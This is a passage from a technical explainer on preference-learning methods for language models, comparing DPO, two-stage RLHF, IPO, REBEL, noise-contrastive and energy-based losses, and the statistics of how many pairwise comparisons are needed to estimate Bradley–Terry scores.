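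With longer responses, similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses also contributes. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score that adds up the representations along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. To test the score, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusals when prompts were unsafe. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the probability of y⁺.

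### Two stages or one

The direct method did better in the original experiments. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a two-stage model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In most later comparisons, the two-stage method has done better. This is puzzling, because the second stage adds no human judgements and the reward model can only lose information from the data.

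Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the direct and two-stage methods give the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy's log-probabilities and both fits reach their optimum. They then compared the methods on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss for both so that the optimiser could not explain a difference. The direct method trained the policy on the recorded pairs. The two-stage method fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size they tried.

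A second pass over the recorded pairs did not close the gap, and nearly tripling the number of sampled pairs hardly widened it. Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model gives one score to a finished text, while a policy has to give each possible next token a probability that depends on the value of everything that could follow it. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, they can estimate the reward more accurately than the policy from the same comparisons. The second stage then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

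If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when writing is no harder than judging, and two tests support it. With summaries of only two words, the second stage added at most about one point. It added nothing when the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, since a model that knew the hidden summary could copy it. Both tests also used machine labels instead of human ones, but the two-stage method kept its advantage in an earlier run with GPT-4o labels and full-length summaries. The evidence still comes from a single kind of task.

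Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method does better when each model may be too limited. They measure a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. The results assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn from the reference policy, and exact optimisation:

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Better method |
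|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | Equal |
| No | No, and one can express more rewards than the other | Either |

Few developers can check which row applies to them. Shi and colleagues think the second row is more realistic than the third, because the optimal policy is usually more complicated than the reward.

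They also show that the methods can perform differently on limited data even when both models are flexible enough. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. The policy's best weights for that token depend on more of the features, because they also reflect what is likely to come second. After n comparisons, the error of a reward model that favours sparse weights is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these bounds are about 0.10 and 1, ignoring constants.

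The advantage shown by these two formulas disappears beyond about 1.1 million comparisons, because d/n falls faster than the other formula. A stricter sparse estimator, with an error of about k log d / n, keeps the advantage but is hard to compute. The proof also fixes the second token's weights at their true values, and standard reward model training does not explicitly favor sparse weights. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, separate reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

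### A squared loss estimates something else

IPO, another direct method, keeps the log-probability ratios but replaces the logistic loss with a square. If h is the change in log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_θ(y⁻|x) ) since the start of training, the loss for a record is (βh − ½)², as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it. When a share p of judges prefers the first response, the average loss is lowest at βh = p − ½, whereas DPO's is lowest at the log-odds:

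| Share preferring the first response | DPO's target for βh | IPO's target for βh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.50 |

IPO's target is finite even for a unanimous pair, which removes one cause of overconfidence. But IPO also relies on an assumption about how preferences combine. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, DPO's targets imply that 88% prefer A to C, and IPO's imply 96%. If 73% also prefer C to D, IPO's targets imply that 119% prefer A to D. No policy can match such preferences exactly under the squared loss, so IPO's fit is a compromise between pairs.

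Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse both losses without the reward-maximisation argument. They assume that one policy gives the best possible value of the loss on every pair and bound how far the trained policy is from that policy. The bound depends on how well the recorded responses cover those the best policy would generate, and on the curvature of the loss.

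Curvature matters because where a loss is nearly flat, a large error barely changes it. The curvature of DPO's loss with respect to the difference d is 0.25 at d = 0 but only 0.0025 at d = 6. Increasing d from 6 to 8 lowers the loss by about 0.002, yet with β = 0.1 it changes the log-probability ratio by 20. A squared loss such as IPO's has the same curvature everywhere. In a small summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's loss did better than DPO's, which is consistent with their theory.

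IPO's squared loss does not solve the problem of responses that nobody compared. *The Importance of Online Data* shows that, without global coverage, IPO can fail even when it minimises its loss perfectly on the data distribution. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO.

### Distilling a reward model

Another option is to fit a separate reward model r̂ and then train the policy to reproduce its score differences on recorded pairs. REBEL, a method from 2024, minimises the square of

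h − η ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

where h is again the change in the log-probability ratio and η sets how far the policy should move for each point of reward. Setting η = 1/β matches the solution of the penalised problem. If the reward model puts y⁺ one point ahead and β is 0.1, the target for h is 10. A bare label gives DPO no finite target for that pair.

Distillation on recorded pairs needs no sampling, and the reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs before the policy is trained. But the policy also inherits the reward model's mistakes. *Beyond RLHF* argues that the statistics of preferences don't justify squaring the error. Its version turns the score difference into a probability, such as 0.73, and trains the policy with that probability as a soft label. A mismatch between differences of 6 and 8 then matters very little, because both mean near-certain preference, whereas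 REBEL penalises it as much as a mismatch between 0 and 2.

### Preference likelihood as distribution learning

*Beyond RLHF* also drops rewards from the starting assumptions. It supposes that an ideal language model π* exists and that judges prefer responses to which π* gives a higher probability:

P(a preferred to b) = π*(a|x)^γ / ( π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ )

This is a Bradley–Terry model with score γ log π*(y|x), where the constant γ controls how strongly differences in probability affect the judges' choices. The maximum-likelihood loss for a record is −log σ( γ log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ) ), which is the DPO loss without the reference policy. The goal is now to recover π* itself, so the natural measure of error is KL(π* ‖ π).

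The paper proves that, with high probability, this error is at most a constant times (C/γ²) · log(N)/n, where N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of comparisons and C measures coverage. Doubling the data halves the bound. The proof assumes that π* is among the candidates and that their centred log-probabilities are bounded. In practice, the method also adds a KL penalty to keep π near the starting model, which the theorem does not cover. Estimating this penalty directly requires sampling from the policy during training, which DPO does not need.

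The assumption about judges is also hard to accept when responses differ in length. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, a 50-token answer has a log-probability of −50 and a 200-token answer has −200. With γ = 0.1, the model predicts that judges choose the longer answer about three times in ten million. DPO largely avoids this because dividing by the reference probability removes most of the effect of length. In the summarisation experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, leaving out the reference policy made the results slightly but consistently worse.

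## Estimating a model whose normalising sum cannot be computed

DPO doesn't have to compute a partition function, because the two responses in a record share it and it cancels. But the loss then has no terms for responses outside the dataset. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling a choice from all possible responses rather than from two. The partition function then stays in the likelihood, so the model must be fitted without computing it exactly.

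### The probability of beating every other response

An energy-based model gives every outcome a number called its energy and makes low-energy outcomes more probable. For preferences, the energy is minus the score:

p(y|x) = e^r(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ e^r(x, y′) over every possible response y′

Here p(y|x) is the probability that a judge prefers y to all other responses, not the probability that a language model writes y. If A, B and C were the only possible responses, with scores 0, 1 and 2, Z would be 11.1 and the probabilities would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

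This is the first stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking of every possible text. The ratio of two responses' probabilities still depends only on the difference between their scores, so choices between two responses still follow the Bradley–Terry model. However, each observation now records the best response overall rather than the better of two.

The term "energy-based" also covers a different kind of model. Lochab and Zhang add a small network to a reward model to give a distribution over the possible *scores* of one response. The distribution's normalising integral is over a single number, so it is far easier to approximate than a sum over texts.

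### Why the gradient needs samples from the model

A record in which y is the best response adds r(x, y) − log Z(x) to the log-likelihood. Differentiating log Z(x) gives an average over the model's own distribution:

∇log p(y|x) = ∇r(x, y) − Σ p(y′|x) ∇r(x, y′)

The first term raises the score of the recorded response. The second lowers the score of every response in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. Suppose A, B and C have separate scores, all zero, and a judge picks C. The gradient is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 for C and −0.33 for each of A and B. At the maximum, each response's probability equals the share of judges who picked it, much as expected wins equal observed wins in a Bradley–Terry fit.

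With language-model responses, the second term is an average over too many responses to compute exactly, but it can be estimated from samples. The usual technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from some response and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts any change that raises the score, and one that lowers the score by t with probability e^(−t), which is 0.37 for a drop of one point. This rule uses only score differences, so Z(x) is not needed. If every proposal is as likely as its reverse and the chain runs long enough, it visits responses in proportion to their probabilities under the model.

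Each training step changes the scores, though, so the chain has to run throughout training. Contrastive divergence reduces the computation by starting each chain at a recorded response and taking only a few steps, but this biases the gradient. Hong and colleagues describe this kind of sampling as usually difficult or computationally demanding, and look for a loss that needs only recorded text.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

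Noise-contrastive estimation avoids computing the sum by training a classifier to distinguish real observations, which have distribution p, from an equal number of artificial ones drawn from a known noise distribution q. The ideal classifier gives y a probability of p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)) of being real, so its log-odds are log p(y) − log q(y). Adding log q(y) to the log-odds gives log p(y), already normalised.

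With noise probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the ideal log-odds are −1.71, −0.20 and 1.20. Adding the logarithms of the noise probabilities gives −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which recovers the correct differences of one point between A and B and between B and C. Without this correction, B would be 1.51 above A, and C would be 2.92 above A.

The method needs a noise distribution that has known probabilities and can produce anything the data distribution can. The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the log-odds. Even then, a poor choice of noise makes the method inefficient. If the noise is random characters, for example, the classifier can distinguish it from real answers while learning little about which answer is best.

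*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the reference policy as the noise. The "real" distribution is π*, the best policy for the KL-penalised reward. It is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/α), where α sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can sample from π*, but the dataset includes a rating for each response, and these ratings are enough to calculate an ideal classifier's output.

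Their first method, InfoNCA, considers K responses, of which one came from π* and the others from π_ref. If the one from π* is response i, the set has probability π*(yᵢ|x) times the reference probabilities of the rest. This equals e^(rᵢ/α) times a factor that is the same for every i, so

P(response i came from π*) = e^(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/α)

InfoNCA uses these probabilities as soft labels and trains the policy so that the same formula, applied to the policy's implicit rewards, produces matching probabilities. As α approaches zero, all the probability in the soft labels moves to the highest-rated response. In that limit, the loss for two responses is the DPO loss.

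The second method, NCA, asks of a single response whether it came from π* or π_ref. The normalising constant doesn't cancel from that question, so NCA includes it in the implicit reward and estimates it by averaging e^(rⱼ/α) over the K rated responses. With ratings of 9, 8, 6 and 3 and α = 1, the two methods aim at the following values:

| Rating | InfoNCA: target probability | NCA: target implicit reward |
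|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.704 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.259 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.035 | −1.96 |
| 3 | 0.002 | −4.96 |

Subtracting 10 from all four implicit rewards would leave InfoNCA's loss unchanged, although every response would become less probable. NCA fixes the level as well as the differences. Its target for the highest-rated response is never below zero, so it never asks for that response to become less probable than it was at the start. For a pair with only a preference label, the loss is

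−log σ(r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is lowest at r⁺ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, but it keeps falling as r⁻ does.

This counters likelihood displacement, but it would also raise B's probability in the earlier three-response example, where the best policy lowers it slightly.

Chen and colleagues prove that both methods recover π* if the responses come from π_ref and the model has unlimited capacity. For InfoNCA, the source of the responses matters less than the theorem suggests, because a policy whose implicit rewards differ by exactly the right amounts fits the soft labels for every set of responses, whichever model wrote them. The source matters when the policy cannot fit all the soft labels exactly and has to trade errors on some against errors on others.

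NCA is more fragile. Its estimate of the normalising constant is biased if the responses come from a source other than the reference policy. The theorem also defines the implicit reward as log(π/π_ref), but the training loss multiplies this by β. The exact solution requires e^(implicit reward) to average 1 over the reference policy's responses. With β below 1, that average is below 1 for any policy that differs from the reference, so no trained policy can satisfy the condition.

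In Chen and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, training on rated responses improved the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. DPO scored 7.34, InfoNCA 7.63 and NCA 7.52. In direct comparisons with DPO, InfoNCA won 56.9% and NCA won 59.4%. A version of DPO with three times as many pairs scored only 7.22 on MT-Bench but won 58.1% of direct comparisons, so much of the advantage in direct comparisons may come from using more of the responses rather than from changing the loss. Chen and colleagues also report that NCA clearly beats DPO in mathematics and coding when both are trained on ordinary preference pairs.

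### Energy discrepancy

Noise-contrastive estimation needs the noise's probabilities. *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) introduces a loss that instead contrasts an observation with perturbed versions of itself. Take a recorded best response y and change it at random into z. If q is the model's distribution over responses, it also implies a distribution over perturbed responses, q(z) = Σ p(z|y′) q(y′), where p(z|y′) is the probability that perturbing y′ produces z. The loss is the average of log q(z) − log q(y). Both terms contain −log Z(x), which cancels and leaves

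log Σ p(z|y′) · e^(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)), summed over y′

Up to a constant, the average loss is the KL divergence between the true and modelled distributions before the perturbation, minus their divergence after it. Perturbing both distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them, so this difference is never negative, and it is zero when the model is right.

The amount of perturbation determines which responses the sum covers. With no perturbation, z equals y, so the loss is always zero and the model learns nothing. If the perturbation erases every trace of y, p(z|y′) is the same for all y′ and the loss is the exact negative log-likelihood, with its full sum. Between these extremes, the sum covers only the responses that could plausibly have turned into z.

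Small perturbations lead to another known method, score matching, which fits the slope of the log-probability around each observation. Such methods are "nearsighted", meaning that they cannot determine how probability divides between two distant clusters. *Energy Discrepancies* reports that the new loss avoids this problem and learned low-dimensional distributions faster and more accurately than score matching or contrastive divergence. Images were harder, because realistic ones occupy a thin part of the space of all pixel values. Text probably has a similar problem, since random changes to tokens mostly produce gibberish.

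The sum over y′ is still long, so a further step estimates it from samples. Draw one z from the recorded response, then draw M negatives from the responses that could have produced z. The loss for the record becomes

log( 1 + Σⱼ e^(r(x, yⱼ) − r(x, y)) ) − log M

where yⱼ is the j-th negative. Hong and colleagues state the conditions under which this works for preferences:

- **Positives.** The recorded responses must be samples from p(y|x), which means that each appears as often as judges would choose it over everything else.
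- **Lost information.** Given z, it must remain uncertain which response it came from.
- **Symmetry.** Changing y into z must be as probable as changing z into y. Replacing a random token with one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary satisfies this.
- **Numbers.** The estimate converges as the numbers of positives and negatives both go to infinity.

The condition that the perturbation loses information is not enough to make the estimate unique. Suppose the perturbation mixes up A with B and C with D, but never turns A or B into C or D. Each z leaves real uncertainty about its origin, yet adding 5 to the scores of both A and B leaves the loss unchanged. The estimate is unique only if chains of perturbations link all the responses, much as chains of comparisons have to link the items in a Bradley–Terry fit.

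### The Infinite Preference Model

Hong and colleagues note that DPO's loss has several minimisers when some response never appears in a comparison. Their Infinite Preference Model is the energy-based model above, with DPO's implicit reward as the score. They prove that it always has a unique maximum-likelihood solution, at which the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, a relation they call "slope-1 linearity".

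The average negative log-likelihood equals a fixed number plus KL(p ‖ q), where p is the true distribution of best responses and q is the model's. The divergence is zero only when q equals p. Taking logarithms of p and q gives the linear relation, and its constant follows because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. The resulting policy is the one that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. To keep Z(x) finite, the proof assumes that people would choose only from a finite set of responses and that all others have a reward of minus infinity.

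The policy does not satisfy that assumption at the start of training. It equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every term in the sum is 1. The sum is over infinitely many texts, so it is infinite. Limiting the length of the texts makes it finite.

A more serious objection is that the theorem compares an energy-based model that has complete information with a Bradley–Terry model that has gaps in its data. It assumes that the energy-based model is fitted to the exact probability of every response being the best. With equally complete information about pairs, the Bradley–Terry model would also determine all the score differences. On a finite dataset, the energy-based model can fail too. If ten judges each picked the best of A, B and C and nobody picked A, the estimate for A would be minus infinity, as it is for a player who never wins.

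### The EPA loss

Energy Preference Alignment (EPA) is Hong and colleagues' practical substitute for the exact likelihood. For one record, the loss is

−log [ e^(r⁺) / ( e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻) + Σⱼ e^(rⱼ) ) ]

The preferred response is the positive, and the rejected response is a *strong negative*, similar to the positive because it answers the same prompt. The remaining terms are *weak negatives*, which are responses to other prompts in the same training batch, scored as if they answered this one. For example, an apology to a professor could be a weak negative for a question about tax. The weak negatives add variety without requiring new text or labels, and removing them gives the DPO loss.

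Suppose the implicit rewards are 0.5 for the preferred response, 0 for the rejected one and −3 for each of two weak negatives. The exponentials are 1.65, 1, 0.05 and 0.05, so the loss is −log(1.65 / 2.75) = 0.51. Without the weak negatives, the loss would be 0.47. If their implicit rewards were 0 instead of −3, it would be 1.04.

The gradient pushes each negative down in proportion to its share of the total in the denominator. When the weak negatives have rewards of −3, each has a share of 0.02, against 0.36 for the rejected response. When they have rewards of 0, all three negatives have a share of 0.22. Training therefore lowers the weak negatives when they score too high and has little effect on them once their scores are low. Hong and colleagues compare this to adding a regulariser to DPO that stops the policy from changing in ways that make mismatched answers more likely.

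They were responding to a preliminary experiment in which, after DPO training, the implicit rewards of mismatched responses were not much lower than those of rejected ones, although a mismatched response is nearly always far worse.

### What carries over from the theorem

The EPA loss departs from the theorem in its positives, its negatives and its number of solutions.

A recorded winner has beaten only one or three other responses, so treating it as the best of all possible responses introduces an error. Hong and colleagues argue that this error is small because the winner would also beat infinitely many nonsensical texts, and only finitely many responses could be better. But those few better responses are the ones that matter for choosing an answer. If A, B and C again have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and each record compares two of them at random, C wins 54% of the records, B 33% and A 13%.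 Their probabilities of being best overall are 67%, 24% and 9%. Fitting the energy-based model exactly to these winners would give scores of 0, 0.95 and 1.42 for A, B and C, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the same records would recover 0, 1 and 2.

The negatives don't come from a symmetric perturbation either. The rejected response is whatever some language model wrote, and a mismatched response is unrelated to the positive. As with uncorrected noise, a text that often appears as a negative can get too low a score. Hong and colleagues point out that the symmetry condition is sufficient but not necessary, so other negatives might also work. They support this with experiments but don't prove it. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they said that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives, but the abstract of the version published in 2025 omits this claim.

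Uniqueness doesn't carry over to EPA. The EPA loss is never below the DPO loss for the same record, and it approaches the DPO loss as the weak negatives' rewards fall towards minus infinity. A policy flexible enough to push those rewards down can therefore reach the same minimum as DPO. The EPA loss rules out solutions in which mismatched responses score well, but it still omits any text that never served as a response or a negative for the prompt. Hong and colleagues argue against DPO by shifting probability to a response that nobody sampled, and the same argument works against EPA.

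A weak negative can also be a good answer, because two prompts in a batch may have almost the same meaning, or one response may be a polite refusal that suits both. EPA treats every weak negative as a certain loser without having a judge check it. Good weak negatives should be rare in a varied dataset and more common in a narrow one, such as a collection of customer-service chats.

### How EPA performed

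Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses per prompt. The paired version keeps the best response and one of the others. They trained each method for three passes through the data with β = 0.01, tried three learning rates and kept the checkpoint with the best MT-Bench score. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The win rates below correct for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

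| Data | Method | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 8.2 | 6.44 |
| Pairs | DPO | 17.4 | 7.55 |
| Pairs | IPO | 13.0 | 7.31 |
| Pairs | NCA | 14.6 | 7.39 |
| Pairs | EPA, two weak negatives | 19.2 | 7.71 |
| Four responses | Plackett–Luce version of DPO | 16.0 | 7.57 |
| Four responses | InfoNCA | 17.3 | 7.50 |
| Four responses | NCA | 15.1 | 7.28 |
| Four responses | EPA, two weak negatives | 22.0 | 7.58 |

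With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone, and most of the results come from a single training run. The 1.8-point gap between EPA and DPO on pairs could therefore be due to chance, though the 4.7-point gap between EPA and InfoNCA on four responses is less likely to be. GPT-4 models both labelled the training data and judged the benchmark responses, so the benchmarks mainly measure how well each method learned GPT-4's preferences.

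These results also reverse the order that Chen and colleagues found on MT-Bench, with DPO ahead of both InfoNCA and NCA. The two teams' starting models scored almost the same, 6.45 and 6.44, but DPO reached 7.34 in one study and 7.55 in the other. Differences in tuning may explain the reversal, and they could equally explain a small advantage of EPA over DPO.

If EPA worked because it approximates the exact likelihood, more negatives should keep helping. The ablations, which vary the number of negatives, only partly fit this. Each cell gives the win rate, with the MT-Bench score in brackets:

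| Weak negatives | One rejected response | Three rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 (7.55) | 17.3 (7.50) |
| 1 | 21.1 (7.29) | not reported |
| 2 | 19.2 (7.71) | 22.0 (7.58) |
| 4 | not reported | 21.3 (7.58) |
| 6 | 16.6 (7.57) | 24.0 (7.35) |
| 8 | not reported | 24.5 (7.19) |
| 10 | not reported | 23.6 (7.43) |

With one rejected response, the win rate falls as weak negatives are added beyond the first, and with six weak negatives it is below DPO's. With three rejected responses, the win rate rises to 24.5% at eight weak negatives, but that setting has the lowest MT-Bench score in the table. Using two weak negatives and no rejected response gives 9.4%, barely better than no preference training. This makes sense if the weak negatives act as a regulariser, which cannot replace the comparisons and can hurt if there is too much of it.

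DPO can also use weak negatives. Hong and colleagues added pairs with a mismatched response as the rejected one. Adding one such pair per prompt raised DPO's win rate to 19.0%, and adding two instead raised it to 18.5%. EPA reached 21.1% with one weak negative and 19.2% with two. Hong and colleagues consider this test irrelevant to their argument, because nothing in the theory connects it to maximum likelihood. For a developer choosing a method, though, it suggests that a good part of the gain comes from the extra negatives rather than the energy-based model.

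Subtracting a constant margin from the score difference helped DPO even more, raising its win rate to 22.3%, compared with 19.2% for plain EPA. EPA with a margin reached 23.0%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a margin acts like extra strong negatives. For example, a margin of 1.4 multiplies the rejected response's term by about four, as if the record had four equally good rejected responses.

EPA's advantage is clearer in other tests. In runs with two random seeds, DPO's MT-Bench score dropped quickly after the first pass through the data, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then fell more slowly. Across different values of β, EPA scored higher than DPO at the same KL divergence when the policy had moved far from the reference, but there was no visible difference close to the reference.

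Hong and colleagues also tested slope-1 linearity directly, on 500 unseen prompts with four rated responses each. The average correlation between implicit rewards and GPT-4's ratings was 0.47 for DPO and 0.58 for EPA, so EPA got closer to a linear relation but was still far from it. The error around a line with a slope of exactly 1 was 5.78 for DPO and 5.26 for EPA. This error is harder to interpret because a Bradley–Terry reward is measured in log-odds, and one point on GPT-4's rating scale need not equal one unit of log-odds.

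However, EPA probably did not produce the improvement that DPO did on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model solved 42.1%, the DPO model 46.3% and the EPA model 41.9%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. On two other tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods were about equal.

Hong and colleagues call the extra computation and memory a major handicap. The probability of a response depends on its prompt, so the network has to process a weak negative again for each prompt it is paired with. DPO processes two responses per record, EPA with two weak negatives processes four, and the setting with the highest win rate processes twelve.

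## How many comparisons are needed and which ones

A dataset can determine a unique finite estimate that is still far from the true scores. Adding comparisons reduces the error, but some comparisons reduce it much more than others.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose judges compare A and B n times, and A's true probability of winning is p = σ(d), where d is the difference between their scores. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, the more precisely the data determine d. The expected curvature is n·p(1 − p), which statisticians call the Fisher information. The standard error of the estimated difference, meaning the typical size of its random error, is about

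1 / √( n·p(1 − p) )

| True difference d | Probability p | Information per comparison | Standard error from 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 240 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.75 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 2.0 | 10,100 |

A lopsided pair is hard to measure because the estimate depends on how often the weaker item wins, and it rarely does. When the true difference is 4, the weaker item wins an average of 1.8 out of 100 comparisons. In about one in six datasets of that size, it never wins and the estimate is infinite, so the 0.75 in the table is only a rough guide.

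Measuring the gap between two items is a different task from finding out which is better. The gap is easiest to measure when the items are close, but that is also when their order is hardest to determine. If the true difference is 0.1, it takes about 1,600 comparisons before the difference is twice its standard error. If the true difference is 1, about 20 are enough.

### Chains and comparison graphs

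The difference between A and C can be estimated through B even if judges never compared A with C directly. Suppose they compared A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, and all three items are equally good. The estimated difference within each pair has a variance (squared standard error) of 0.04. These variances add, so the estimated difference between A and C has a variance of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.28. If the dataset also has 100 direct comparisons of A and C, combining the direct and indirect estimates lowers the standard error to 0.16. The variances combine like electrical resistances in series and parallel.

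A chain of comparisons can estimate a difference more precisely than direct comparisons. If A is 4 points above C and B lies halfway between them, 100 direct comparisons of A with C give a standard error of 0.75. Fifty comparisons of A with B and fifty of B with C give 0.62, because these pairs are more evenly matched. This improvement depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that differences add up.

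The same rules apply to a whole comparison graph. Here are four ways to spend 450 comparisons on ten equally good items:

| Design | Standard error, best-measured pair | Standard error, worst-measured pair | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair 10 times | 0.28 | 0.28 | 100 |
| One item against each of the others 50 times | 0.28 | 0.40 | 50 |
| A line, with each item against the next 50 times | 0.28 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
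| Two groups of five, with every pair inside a group 22 times and one pair across the groups 10 times | 0.27 | 0.74 | 3.5 |

The spectral gap is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number of comparisons between each pair elsewhere. The gap is zero if the graph is disconnected, and small if removing a few comparisons would disconnect it. For equally good items, no score difference has a standard error above √(8/gap). If the items differ in quality, the Laplacian has to weight each comparison by its information, p(1 − p). Fang and colleagues report a version of the gap that adjusts for how often each item was compared. This adjusted gap is 0.53 for a study of dominance among monkeys and 0.05 for men's tennis.

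If each pair of n items enters the dataset at random with probability q, a given item has no comparisons with probability of about e^(−nq), so the expected number of such items is about n·e^(−nq). This number falls below one when q exceeds (log n)/n, which is also roughly where the comparison graph becomes connected. With 1,000 items, each item at this threshold is compared with about 7 others, which requires about 3,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs.

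Error bounds that hold at this threshold were proved later. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2020 proof that the largest error of any item shrinks to zero needed q to be of order (log n)³/n, or about 330 opponents each for 1,000 items if constants are ignored. Later proofs need only order (log n)/n. Even when the graph is connected, the scores can be imprecise. If an item is compared once with each of seven evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, its score has a standard error of 0.76, and reducing that to 0.2 takes 100 comparisons. Most of the sharp results assume that comparisons are spread evenly at random, and Fang and colleagues list a general theory for uneven graphs as an open problem.

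### Linear scores on shared features

When the score is θ·φ(x, y), the number of items no longer matters, and the number of features takes its place. Zhu and colleagues bound the error for m features and n records. If the feature differences δₖ span every direction, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

√( (1/n) Σₖ [ (θ̂ − θ*)·δₖ ]² ) ≤ (C/γ) · √( (m + log(1/ε)) / n )

where θ̂ is the estimate, θ* is the truth and C is a fixed constant. The left side is the typical error in the score difference *over the recorded pairs*. It is of order √(m/n), so halving it takes four times as many records. With 4,096 features and the 40,476 pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference, √(m/n) is 0.32. If all the preferences are nearly even, the large-sample formula gives a typical error of twice that, or 0.64 points.

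The bound can be small even when the error on new pairs is large. Suppose the score depends on whether a response contains a list and whether it cites a source. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with nearly even preferences, every pair differs in whether the responses contain a list, but only 100 pairs differ in whether they cite a source. If the two differences are uncorrelated, the standard errors of the weights are 0.02 for lists and 0.2 for sources. The typical error over the recorded pairs is only 0.03, because so few of them differ in citing a source. The typical error is 0.2 on new pairs that always differ in this way.

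The theorem assumes that the features are fixed without using the labels. If the same records also train the network that produces the features, m understates the fit's freedom. The theorem also assumes that the labels are independent given the pairs, and that some θ within the allowed range gives the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. If no such θ exists, the fit approaches the closest probabilities the model can produce, as the next section explains.

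The remaining assumption, that scores are bounded, determines γ. If no score difference can exceed M, then γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)), which is the information p(1 − p) in the most lopsided comparison allowed. Dividing by γ multiplies the bound by 9.5 for M = 2, by 57 for M = 4 and by 405 for M = 6. This exponential growth reflects the worst case, so the actual error can be far smaller than the bound when most of the compared pairs have similar scores.

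*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a bound that does not require linear scores. It assumes that the true reward function is one of R candidates, all with rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − ε, the squared errors in the preference probabilities sum to at most log(R/ε) over all the records. For a million candidates, 10,000 records and ε = 0.05, the typical error in a probability is at most 0.04. To bound the squared errors in score differences, the paper multiplies the sum by 2e ≈ 5.4, but the factor should be (2e)² ≈ 30 because the slope it comes from is squared. With the corrected factor, the typical error in a score difference is at most 0.22 points. If a model has m weights and each can take ten values, log R is 2.3m, so the average squared error is again of order m/n.

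### Neural networks

Results for neural networks depend on assumptions that are harder to meet. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume only that the true reward is a bounded, smooth function of m inputs and that training finds the network with the highest likelihood. The main term in their bound shrinks like n^(−β/(m + 2β)), where the smoothness β is roughly the number of derivatives the reward has. With 10 inputs and β = 2, halving this term takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 inputs it takes 2^2050 times as many, so the theorem can't explain why reward models learn anything from 40,000 pairs. Real rewards probably depend on far fewer combinations of the inputs, but the theorem does not use this.

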